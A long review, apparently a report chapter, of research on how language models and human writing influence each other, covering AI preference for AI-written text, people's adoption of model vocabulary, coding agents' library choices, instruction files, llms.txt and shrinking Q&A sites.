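People increasingly ask models to choose things for them, which gives sellers and authors a reason to write in whatever way models favour. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed models two descriptions of each of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, one written by a person and one by a model. The models had to recommend one item from each pair, and human judges made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written each description.

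| Item | Models choosing GPT-4's text | People choosing GPT-4's text | Models choosing GPT-3.5's text | People choosing GPT-3.5's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

People also favoured GPT-4's text for papers and films, so the models' choices there may partly reflect better writing. People and models disagreed most clearly on products, where people preferred the human descriptions. Laurito and colleagues had only 13 human judges, all research assistants, and describe the comparison as preliminary.

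*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the order of the descriptions alone decided about 40% of the choices in a typical set of comparisons. Because every model saw each pair in both orders, those choices pull the results towards 50% and probably hide some of the preference for AI text.

Żatuchin mainly asked whether each model favoured its own writing. Five models had both written and judged the product descriptions, so he could separate a model's general preference for AI text from any extra preference for its own. This extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance, and given the data it is unlikely to be much above 4 points. All five models chose GPT-4's descriptions at least 77% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but his analysis uses the original study's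 public data.

A preference shared by different models pushes text across the web in one direction, whereas if every model favoured only its own style, their preferences would partly cancel out. Laurito's finding doesn't contradict Graphite's, because Laurito's descriptions covered the same item whoever wrote them, while Graphite's articles contained the model's own answer to the question.

The evidence from résumés is more mixed. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models rewrite 2,245 résumés written before generative AI became common. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants whose résumés came from the model that screened them were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written ones. DeepSeek-V3 also favoured its own versions over those of other models, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did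 not do so consistently. Telling the screening model to ignore where a résumé came from, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the preference for AI text over human text by 17% to 63%.

### Where the preference disappears

Whether a model favours AI-written text can depend on what it is asked to judge. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to rate human passages and AI rewrites from 1 to 5. Both models rated the AI versions higher for general quality. When the models rated how suitable a passage was for answering a particular question, GPT-3.5's preference was no longer statistically significant. GPT-3.5 also rated correct human passages above its own incorrect ones.

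Llama 2 did not follow this pattern. Asking about suitability roughly halved its preference on one set of questions and doubled it on the other. On the second set, it also kept favouring its own passages even when they contained false answers. The title's claim that models are "not biased" in this setting therefore holds for GPT-3.5 but not for Llama 2. Both models are now very old.

These results fit Riis's distinction between publishing what is typical and publishing what meets a standard. Systems that reward text for looking like a good passage tend to favour AI text, but whether AI wrote it matters less when a system checks for a correct answer. Checking correctness can't protect variety when many answers are equally good, as with Graphite's lists of streamers.

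Search engines also use information that none of these experiments included, such as links from other sites. Rewarding links probably lowers the ranking of much AI text at present, even when its wording suits a retriever. Visokay and colleagues found that sites with few incoming links produced nearly four-fifths of the increase in AI text since 2021.

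## Are people starting to write and speak like language models?

People have picked up some of the words that ChatGPT uses especially often, even in unscripted speech. The changes in speech are modest, though, and some have already reversed. Published writing has changed much more, probably because people accept or paste text that a model wrote.

The difference matters because, in Hardt's calculation, fresh human text keeps pulling new models back towards human writing only if that text stays independent of the models. Lee (2023), in *On the Amplification of Linguistic Bias through Unintentional Self-reinforcement Learning*, warned that people might absorb a model's vocabulary, tone and flow. Developers who trained only on human-written text would then still pass on the habits of earlier models. Lee also suggested that later models might benefit by learning more quickly from such text.

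Technology influenced language before language models existed. Vanmassenhove (2025), in *Losing our Tail, Again*, cites printing, which helped standardise spelling, and spell-checkers, which favour the forms they recognise. Vanmassenhove argues that language models are a bigger change because they write the text themselves.

When people copy models, the effect on training is the same as if more of the text were AI-written. In the earlier illustration, *m* was the share of training text that comes from the last model, and *e* was the share of its output that a model shifts towards wording it prefers. Suppose half of new text is AI-written, and people take 30% of their own usage from models. The human half then adds 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so *m* rises from 0.5 to 0.65. With *e* at 0.05, the preferred wording ends up with a weight of

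0.05 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.65) = 0.13,

compared with 0.095 if people don't copy. Even a perfect AI detector would miss this change, because it would still count half of the text as human.

### What changed on new websites

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, tested several common complaints about AI text. They drew monthly samples of web pages first saved between August 2022 and May 2025 by the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that keeps copies of the web. They balanced the samples by date, type of address and depth within a site, and limited the weight of heavily archived sites. From the oldest saved copy of each page, they kept the longest paragraph if it was in English and had at least 100 words.

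Pangram's commercial detector then sorted the text into AI-written, AI-assisted and human. By mid-2025, about 35% of new websites were AI-written or AI-assisted, the same share that the Pew Research Center found among dated pages a year later. The share of new websites was close to zero before ChatGPT, but the detector missed text from the two oldest models in the researchers' tests, so it may have overlooked some early machine-written pages. The team compared four detectors and chose Pangram's, then applied for a research grant from Pangram that paid for its use.

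Dolezal and colleagues also surveyed 853 people, nearly all in the US, about six complaints, and checked whether each problem grew as the share of AI-written text rose. With so few months of data, a correlation must reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant.

| Complaint | Monthly measure | Correlation with AI share | Respondents who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer distinct ideas | Similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 | 61% |
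| More false information | Share of checked claims that were false | −0.19 | A majority |
| Artificial cheerfulness | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 72% |
| Fewer links to sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 70% |
| More padding | How much the text can be compressed | −0.02 | 61% |
| One uniform style | Overlap in three-letter sequences | 0.24 | 83% |

Only the correlations for similar meaning and positive tone are significant. The AI share rose over the period, so anything else that was rising would also correlate with it. But AI pages were also more positive than human pages, with an average score of 0.70 compared with 0.34, and more similar to each other, with an average of 0.070 compared with 0.053. Both similarity scores are very low because random pages cover unrelated subjects. AI pages may also resemble each other because businesses use AI more than other site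 owners do and write about similar things.

The other results are weak evidence that the complaints are wrong. Fifty people checked facts in five articles each, so they covered at most 250 articles, or seven or eight a month. A sample that small could easily miss a moderate rise in errors. The test of style is also crude, because three-letter sequences depend on a page's topic as well as its style. The paper also describes this measure differently in two places.

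None of these tests shows whether people have changed how they write, because the monthly samples combine human and AI pages. Comparing only the human pages from 2022 and 2025 would be a better test.

### Writing with a model's suggestions

Experiments can separate a model's words from a person's. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 writers to write 300 short essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with suggestions from GPT-3, and one with suggestions from InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. The software recorded every keystroke, so the researchers knew whether each character came from the writer or the model.

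GPT-3 and InstructGPT each supplied about a third of the text, but only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between essays on the same topic was 0.154 for unaided essays, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. By one measure, 94% of the main points in the unaided essays were distinct, compared with 88% in those written with InstructGPT. The parts that people typed themselves stayed as varied as before, so the loss of variety came from the model's sentences. This fits the earlier evidence that preference training narrows a model's style.

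*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) describes a story-writing experiment by Doshi and Hauser. In it, writers who received ideas from a model produced better stories, but their stories were more like one another.

AI suggestions can also make different groups of people write more alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the US to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to email a boss asking for leave. Some participants saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

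The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. A simple classifier identified the writer's country 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails, which mentioned no national dishes or festivals, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. With suggestions, Indian writers moved further towards Americans' natural style than Americans moved towards the Indian style. Indian participants' essays about Diwali, for example, lost details of worship and gained phrases about "happiness and warmth".

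Grammar correction doesn't seem to explain the change, since suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups. The Indian writers' vocabulary became more varied, rising to the American level, so a group of texts can become more alike even as each one uses a wider range of words. The evidence is weaker than the reported significance levels imply, because the tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent although only 118 people wrote them.

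GPT-4o supplied 53% of the text in the Indian participants' assisted essays and 42% in the Americans', so the model's own writing may again account for much of the convergence. The study did not test whether people kept the new style after the suggestions stopped.

### Do different models give the same answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that different companies' models largely share the same habits. If so, people who copy different models would move in similar directions. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real chats, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. The average similarity in meaning between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen gave exactly the same answer.

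In the paper's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They describe the answers as forming two main groups, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test of metaphors for time with 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers and weavers in 13.6%. There were also many less common images, such as pickpockets, fires and glaciers, partly because some models offered several metaphors at once. In a set of answers from 43 models that Jiang's team shared, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. The description of two groups, rivers and weavers, is therefore wrong, but the river metaphor is even more dominant than that description suggests. Time was also one of the least varied of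 the 12 subjects tested.

They also question what a similarity of 0.8 means. Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score high even when their ideas differ. Among pairs with clearly different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. Neither study collected human answers, and people may well compare time to a river just as often.

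Schaeffer and colleagues report that changing the prompt reliably made the models' answers more varied. How much a model narrows people's writing therefore depends partly on what they ask for, although many users will probably accept the first answer.

### Published research papers

Scientific papers are useful for measuring changes in writing because there are millions of them and they are dated. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) looked for words that had become unexpectedly common in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Earlier surges mostly involved nouns for new subjects, but the surges in 2023 and 2024 involved verbs and adjectives related to style. From these words, the paper estimates that researchers used language models on at least 10% of abstracts in 2024.

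Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, refined this method and applied it to 1.19 million full papers. For each marker word, they extended the trend from 2018–2022 to estimate the share *h* of papers that would contain it if models didn't exist. If the observed share is *q*, the share of papers written with a model's help is at least

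(*q* − *h*) / (1 − *h*).

The word "these", for example, should have appeared in 33% of abstracts in December 2025 but appeared in 50%. That implies that at least 25% of abstracts (0.17 / 0.67) were written with a model's help. The true share is higher because many AI-assisted abstracts don't contain "these". Counting abstracts that contain any of a large set of marker words brings the estimate much closer to the true share.

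By this method, 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of AI help in December 2025. A paper counts even if a model edited only part of it. In passages of equal length, the signs appeared in 68% of Discussion sections but 32% of Methods sections.

Before ChatGPT, papers from countries where most people don't speak English natively used the marker words much less than papers from English-speaking countries. By 2025 the two groups used them about equally often. Papers from around the world have become more alike, partly because models help authors write in a second language.

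The method assumes that word use by unaided authors has followed its old trend. If they have picked up the marker words, the method overestimates AI use. For example, if "these" would now appear in 40% of unaided abstracts instead of 33%, the minimum share of AI-assisted abstracts would fall from 25% to 17%. If authors avoid words known as signs of AI, the method underestimates AI use. Holzwarth and colleagues believe that direct editing by models matters more than either effect, and their estimates fit surveys of researchers. In one survey from mid-2025, over 70% said they used models for writing.

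AI help doesn't always make a whole field's writing less varied. Kosch and colleagues analysed all 14,262 papers published from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, the main conference on how people use computers. Vocabulary became more varied, and sentence lengths did not become more uniform. Papers began to share more phrases in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, but by 2026 this overlap had returned to its historical level.

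CHI papers also became harder to read and used longer words, and this shift too seems to have begun before authors could have used ChatGPT. Kosch and colleagues conclude that models sped up an existing trend. That is plausible, but one conference's history can't rule out other causes, such as changes in who publishes there or in its length rules. Someone who compared only papers from before and after 2022 could have attributed the whole change to ChatGPT.

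### Unscripted speech

Speech is a better test than writing of whether people's own habits have changed, because people can't paste text into a spontaneous conversation. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compares 22 million words from 17 conversational podcasts on science and technology, half from before 2022 and half from after. It tracks 20 words that AI overuses, with 87 synonyms as a comparison.

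On a weighted average, the AI-associated words became about 23% more common, while the synonyms rose by an insignificant 3%. Among individual words, "surpass" and "boast" more than doubled, but "crucial" and "realm" became significantly less common. "Delve" rose by 47%, but it went from only about 30 uses to 50, so the increase could be chance. The choice of podcasts may also have affected the result, because Lex Fridman's show supplied about a fifth of the words before 2022 and nearly a third after.

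A much larger study can better separate ChatGPT's influence from trends already under way. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 824,634 podcast episodes, with data that now run to 2026. They used software to keep only conversations that sounded spontaneous. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they combined words it doesn't favour into a mixture whose frequency had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. They used the mixture's later frequency to estimate how often people would have said the favoured word without ChatGPT.

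From 13 to 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology episodes than this estimate. The increase was 32% in education, just short of statistical significance, and 31% in business. The word's use changed little in a general sample of podcasts (up 9%) or in sports (down 7%).

Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common and 8 less common. The change was clear for only 15, of which 13 became more common. To check whether these words were already on the rise, the researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released in each of 28 earlier months, and found no similar increase. Some of the words may still have become popular for other reasons in late 2022, but a general fashion for formal language seems unlikely to explain the increase.

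In the podcast study, words that ChatGPT avoids did not become less common in speech. But Geng and Trotta (2025) report in *Human-LLM Coevolution* that "is" and "are" have been declining in the abstracts of papers on the preprint server arXiv. This difference fits the idea that models edit such words out of papers while people keep saying them, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the podcast study left out very common words such as "is".

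### Picking up a chatbot's words in one sitting

Yakura and colleagues also tested whether people pick up words from a chatbot. In their experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". Participants then spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles and described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

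Random assignment makes this good evidence that a chatbot can change which words people use, at least for a few minutes. People also pick up words from each other to a similar degree, but millions of people talk to the same model, so its word choices can spread much further than any one person's. The experiment can't show whether the new words last for weeks or whether people pick up deeper features, such as sentence structure or ways of arguing.

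### Avoiding the signs of AI

Some people have begun to avoid words associated with AI. Geng and Trotta counted words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million arXiv papers from 2018 to 2024. "Delve" and "intricate" became much more common after ChatGPT's release, then began to fall in the spring of 2024, soon after researchers publicly identified such words as signs of AI. "Significant", which ChatGPT also uses unusually often but is less readily taken as a sign of AI, kept rising.

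Newer models could also explain the decline. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Geng and Trotta argue that this was too late to cause a drop that began in April. But the models' word choices have also changed. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) suggests that human feedback during training may have caused the overuse, perhaps because hurried raters treated certain words as signs of quality. Raters who know these words' reputation may now give lower scores to text that uses them.

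In podcasts, "delve" peaked in mid-2024 and then fell to 15% below the level expected without ChatGPT in science and technology, and 35% below it in the general sample. Yakura and colleagues think speakers began avoiding a word that others might associate with AI. But later GPT models use "delve" less than people do, so some speakers could be copying the newer models. Other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", have stayed more common than before.

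A language model may have written or revised a text that contains few of the words models are known to overuse. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o-mini to revise abstracts without using "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing", those words became rarer in the revised abstracts. A developer who looked only for such words would wrongly count some of this text as human.

### How much have people copied?

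The 30% copying rate in the opening calculation looks high compared with the evidence from speech. We can estimate the rate in speech roughly with Thejaswi and colleagues' formula, in which a person moves a fraction λ of the way from their own style to the model's. Suppose ChatGPT used "delve" ten times as often as people did. A 44% rise in speakers' use of the word would then mean they had moved 0.44 / 9, or about 5%, of the way to the model's usage. If ChatGPT used it three times as often, the figure would be 22%.

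With 5% copying, *m* rises only from 0.5 to 0.525, and the final weight from 0.095 to 0.10. Even 5% may be too high for language as a whole, because "delve" was one of ChatGPT's most distinctive words and later became less common. But it may be too low for writing, since people who edit AI drafts every day probably see far more of a model's style than podcast guests do.

Yakura and colleagues argue that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor for training. Their evidence shows that it is not fully independent of models, but the changes they measured are small, and a partly independent source can still pull models back towards human usage. Recent writing that people certainly produced without AI would give a better estimate of how far their habits have changed. Supervised, handwritten school exams from before and after 2022 would be a good source.

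## Are software and websites being changed to suit language models?

People are changing software projects and websites to suit language models, but there is little evidence so far that the changes help models handle them better. Programmers write instruction files for coding agents, which are programs that use a model to edit files, run commands and test the result. Website owners publish summaries for chatbots, but hardly any chatbots read them.

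The evidence is stronger for programming languages and libraries (collections of ready-made code). Models work much better with popular ones and often choose them by default. It is less clear whether this is pushing other tools out of use.

### Which tools models choose

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on programming tasks that didn't name a library. On 525 Python tasks, the three libraries each model used most were NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib, all long established. NumPy appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions didn't use it. When the models had to start a web server, they used Flask, which dates from 2010, in 88% of responses and FastAPI, a 2018 library that was gaining GitHub stars faster, in 9%.

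The models kept using the same libraries where the reference solutions didn't use them, which is better evidence that the models were unusually narrow than the total number of libraries they used. Each model used between 32 and 39 in total, which Twist and colleagues consider very few, but the reference solutions used only 34.

The models also preferred Python when the task left the language open. Twist and colleagues chose five projects for which Python is a poor fit, such as a trading platform that has to react very quickly. Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety. Yet when the researchers asked the models to list the best languages for each project, the top recommendation matched the language they actually used in only 7 of the 40 cases. The preference for Python therefore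 seems to be a coding habit rather than a lack of knowledge about the alternatives.

Those eight models are now old, and newer ones behave differently. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* tested Claude Fable 5 on four new projects with requests like "add caching". The model wrote its own code instead of installing a product in 21.4% of its choices, compared with 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also rarely or never chose some established products. It never picked LaunchDarkly, a service from 2014 for switching features on and off, and it picked the database library Prisma once and its newer rival Drizzle 13 times. In other categories it chose the leading product more often than older models had, and it picked GitHub Actions and Stripe every time in theirs. Amplifying sells similar tests to companies that want models to pick their products.

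Models from different companies don't always make the same choices. *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents and found the same first choice in 7 of 12 categories. In six of those seven, that choice was to write custom code. Where the agents favour different products, their effects on the market partly cancel out.

### How much worse are models with unpopular languages?

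Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, had five models solve 3,011 programming puzzles in each of nine languages. The title refers to the idea that the rich get richer. An online judge ran each solution once, and the models had no chance to correct mistakes. These are the results for the best model and one of the weakest:

| Language | Popularity rank, June 2025 | Solved by DeepSeek-V3 | Solved by Qwen3-Turbo |
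|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1 | 80% | 37% |
| Java | 4 | 79% | 33% |
| Go | 7 | 77% | 33% |
| Rust | 13 | 71% | 2% |
| Erlang | 46 | 24% | 0% |
| Racket | Unranked | 21% | 3% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that a more capable model can't make up for a programming language's unpopularity. That fits the results for Erlang and Racket, but not those for Rust, which is moderately popular. Qwen solved 35 percentage points fewer puzzles in Rust than in Python, while DeepSeek, the more capable model, solved only 9 points fewer.

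The scores for the least popular languages may also be too low. Two of the five models solved none of the puzzles in Erlang, which could partly reflect a problem with how the researchers formatted or cleaned the code. Most failures in Erlang and Racket were compile errors, meaning the computer couldn't turn the code into a working program. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that models hadn't learned the basics of these languages, but compile errors also caused most of one model's failures in C++ and Java. A coding agent today would see the error message and try again.

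In a second test, the researchers let coding tools make repeated attempts to build 17 applications with six combinations of frameworks, the larger libraries that give an application its structure. The tools usually finished within three attempts when using popular combinations such as React and Express. With less common ones such as SolidJS and Actix, they often needed more than five attempts or never finished.

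New libraries could face the same difficulty, since a model can't have learned a library released after its training data was collected. But the framework test compares popular tools with less popular ones, and these differ in more than age. A better test would follow one library from its release and measure how models' success with it changes as examples accumulate.

### How a popular library could become more popular

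Suppose libraries A and B do the same job equally well, and 60% of existing code uses A. A model that has learned this proportion from its training data would choose A 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, from 1.5 to 1 to 2.25 to 1, so the model would choose A 69% of the time.

Now suppose models make 40% of the choices in new code, people make the rest, and the next model trains only on the new code. If people go on choosing A 60% of the time, A's share of new code is

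0.4 × 0.69 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.64.

The next model trains on more examples of A and chooses it 75% of the time, which raises A's share to 66%. After more rounds the share levels off at about 70%, because people's own preferences limit it.

If people instead choose whatever is already common, A's share rises to 64%, 68%, 74% and 80%, and passes 90% in the sixth round. A has no technical advantage in either case. As with prose, the loop is much stronger when people have no independent preferences.

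The 40% in this example is close to a real figure. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that more than 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) on GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. But most changes to a program don't involve choosing a library. If models made only 5% of library choices, and people kept their own preferences, A's share would settle at 60.5%.

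### What agents do in real projects

Coding agents rarely add new libraries to existing software. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2025) examined 26,760 pull requests by five agents and found that only 1.3% added a new library to a project's list of requirements. The agents used 3,988 different outside libraries, which Twist and Zhang contrast with the narrow library preferences seen in earlier tests.

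That variety may reflect the choices of the people who started the projects more than those of the agents. The pull requests came from 1,832 projects that already had their own libraries, and an agent that fits in with a project will use those. Agents have more influence when they create a new project, because they choose many libraries at once. The study also covers only projects with more than 100 stars, which leaves out most small projects that people start with an agent's help.

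Fewer people might release new libraries if models made doing so pointless. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) tracks new packages in the public registries where programmers download libraries. In the Python registry, growth slowed after ChatGPT's release but picked up again from February 2025, as coding agents began to spread. In the registry for Ruby, a less popular language, the number of new packages had been falling by 16.5% a year before ChatGPT's release, after which its annual growth rate rose by about 42 percentage points.

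Agents make packages easier to write, so this increase doesn't show that anyone uses the new ones. But it is evidence against the idea that AI has stopped people from creating new tools, even for a programming language that was becoming less popular.

### Why TypeScript overtook Python

In August 2025 TypeScript became the most used language on GitHub, ahead of Python and JavaScript. TypeScript is a version of JavaScript in which programmers can declare what kind of data each variable holds. If a programmer declares that a variable is text, TypeScript reports an error when other code uses it as a number.

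GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* attributes the shift largely to AI. These declarations give a model clearer constraints, so its code is more reliable, and programmers return to languages that gave them less trouble. GitHub calls this a "convenience loop". The loop would be a clear case of rearrangement, because programmers would be choosing a language partly for how well models handle it.

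GitHub's figures show only that TypeScript grew while AI use grew, and GitHub has a commercial interest in AI coding because it sells Copilot, an AI coding assistant. TypeScript was already spreading before ChatGPT, and popular web frameworks had begun to set up new projects in it by default. TypeScript's type declarations also help human programmers catch mistakes. A better test of whether AI tools drove the growth would compare how fast similar teams switched to TypeScript with and without them.

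TypeScript's rise also doesn't fit the simplest version of the loop, in which models' defaults decide which languages people use. The models that Twist and colleagues tested strongly preferred Python, so Python should have kept its lead. GitHub argues that AI has made some awkward languages more attractive, such as the shell languages used to automate tasks on a computer, because a model now does the tedious part. That effect would make the mix of languages more varied.

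Popular programming languages and libraries attracted users because of their popularity long before language models existed. Gu and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which a language's adoption depended more on its available libraries, existing code and community size than on its technical merits. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) cites research in which developers generally had no clear rationale for selecting a library and chose whatever met their immediate needs. Such developers would follow a model's suggestion, but they would also have followed a popular tutorial. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate AI's contribution from these older influences.

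### Instruction files for coding agents

Instruction files are the clearest example of people changing software projects for models. Developers add a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md to tell coding agents how to build and test a project and which rules to follow. *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the number of AGENTS.md files in public GitHub projects grew about 70-fold between August 2025 and November 2026, or by about a third every month. The count excludes copied and archived projects, so duplicates don't explain the growth.

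Context files such as AGENTS.md have helped coding agents less than their popularity suggests. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested several agents on real programming tasks and found that the files didn't significantly improve their success, although the agents followed the instructions and explored and tested the code more thoroughly. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a larger study of Claude-based agents that also found no significant effect on correctness.

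These tests may miss part of the files' benefit. A team might write a file to keep agents out of certain folders or to make them follow the team's naming rules, and an agent's code can pass every test even if the agent ignored both instructions. But the results are evidence against the idea that these files are making projects much easier for agents to work on.

Among GitHub projects created in the year to September 2026, those with an agent configuration file averaged eight times as many commits (saved changes) as those without. GitHub describes this as a correlation. The file may not be the cause, because people who plan to use agents heavily are more likely to write one, and agents produce many commits.

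Coding agents are now common enough that their habits could shape a lot of code. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found traces of them in 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects by February 2026. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), GitHub's activity totals generally include private projects. Crawlers can't collect those, so it is less certain how much of the agents' code ends up in a training corpus.

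### Web pages for AI readers

A website owner can publish a file called llms.txt with a short summary of the site and an annotated list of its most important pages. The file is meant to save models from having to extract text from the code of ordinary web pages. As a blog post by Common Crawl explains, it doesn't restrict anything, unlike the older robots.txt, which site owners use to ask crawlers to stay away from certain pages.

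Estimates of how many websites have an llms.txt file vary widely. The search-analysis company Sistrix puts the figure at under 0.005% of all websites. SE Ranking's *Does LLMs.txt impact your AI visibility and citations?* found the file on 10% of nearly 300,000 domains, and Ahrefs' *We Analyzed 137K Sites* found it on 28% of 137,210. The two larger figures probably come from samples with many professionally run sites, whose owners keep up with search advice.

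Ahrefs found that 97% of llms.txt files received no visits. Bots made 96% of the requests for the rest, but many were not the AI systems that site owners had in mind. The bot that previews links in the chat app Slack fetched the files more often than the crawler for Perplexity, an AI search engine. SE Ranking found no correlation between having the file and how often language models cited a site. Its comparison wasn't an experiment, but a file that few AI crawlers open is unlikely to have much effect on citations.

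Some companies go further and build sets of pages only for models. Search Engine Land, a trade publication, reports that Google's John Mueller doubted the value of such pages because models have learned from ordinary web pages from the start. He compared the pages to the keywords tag, a hidden list of search terms that site owners once added and search engines came to ignore.

The spread of llms.txt probably owes a lot to fashion and software vendors. Search Engine Land reports that some site-checking tools flag a missing file as a fault. The files also misled people in December 2025, when they appeared across many of Google's developer sites and looked like an endorsement. Google removed the one in its search documentation within a day. Mueller said an update to the publishing system had added the files, and that many of the teams responsible for the content hadn't noticed.

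Changing the visible text of a page may work better. In *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (2023), Aggarwal and colleagues edited web pages and had a model answer questions from them. Adding quotations, statistics or references increased a page's share of the answer by up to about 40%, while repeating keywords did little. The experiment was a simulation with an older model, and part of the gain was taken from the other pages in the same answer, so it would shrink if every site made the same changes. Accurate references and statistics can also help human readers, so it is hard to tell whether a site added them for people or for machines.

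### Fewer public questions

The most damaging change to the web may be that people post less on public question-and-answer sites. Stack Overflow, where programmers ask questions and vote on each other's answers, has long been a source of training text about code. Twist and colleagues note that activity on such sites fell after ChatGPT's release, citing a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs. That study compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. Within six months of the release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to these sites.

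The comparison matters because Stack Overflow's traffic was already declining before ChatGPT, so a simple count of questions would overstate AI's effect. The decline seems to have continued. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 people answered the survey. About 65,000 had answered two years earlier, though changes in how Stack Overflow ran or advertised the survey could also explain some of the drop.

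A Stack Overflow page often records what finished code leaves out, including the error message, what the person tried first, several competing answers, and comments from years later saying that the best answer no longer works. Later corpora will contain fewer such records for software released since 2022. Models can still learn a new library from its documentation and from projects that use it, but documentation describes how the software should behave, and most questions were about cases where it behaved differently.

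The 2024 study found a larger fall in posts about the most widely used programming languages. In this respect, the decline hurts popular languages more than rare ones and works slightly against the rich-get-richer pattern, although models have plenty of other examples of the popular languages.

Some of the lost information still exists in private, because programmers now describe their errors to chatbots and often report whether the suggested fix worked. The chatbot companies may be able to train on these conversations, depending on their terms and the user's settings, but nobody else can crawl them. Stack Overflow also sells AI developers access to its archive. The supply of human answers may therefore shrink much more for builders of open corpora than for the largest companies.

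### What could weaken the loop

A coding agent can use a library it doesn't remember from training by opening the current documentation, reading the library's source code and copying the style of the surrounding project. This should help new libraries most, since models have seen the fewest examples of them. It also gives developers a reason to write clear documentation for agents. That would still be a change made to suit models, but it would help new libraries compete.

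Training by trial and error can also make up for a shortage of examples on the web. A developer can have a model write programs in a rare language, run them, and reward the ones that pass their tests. As with other checked synthetic data, the results add information that the model didn't already have. The method needs good tests and a working compiler, which exist for many languages that few people use. But companies may not think a language with few users is worth the expense, so this extra training could still go mainly to popular languages.

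More capable models also need less help from their surroundings, as Floridi's account of enveloping would predict. A model that reads ordinary web pages well gains little from llms.txt, and one that can work out how a project is organised needs fewer instructions. But if models write more code themselves, as Fable 5 did, programmers may have less reason to look for a library. In Amplifying's test, the model wrote its own cache (a temporary store of data) in 16 of its 28 choices about caching, but each time it left a note naming Redis, an established product, as the later replacement.

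## What does this do to tests of what models can do?

A model's test score can rise without any improvement in the model if more of the test consists of material that models handle well. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right when they are worded the way models write, and 60% of all other questions. If a quarter of the test is model-like, its total score is

0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 60% = 65%.

If three-quarters of the questions in the next edition are model-like, the same model scores 75%. A change like this can also reverse a ranking. Another model that scores 70% on both kinds of question would rank above it on the old edition but below it on the new one.

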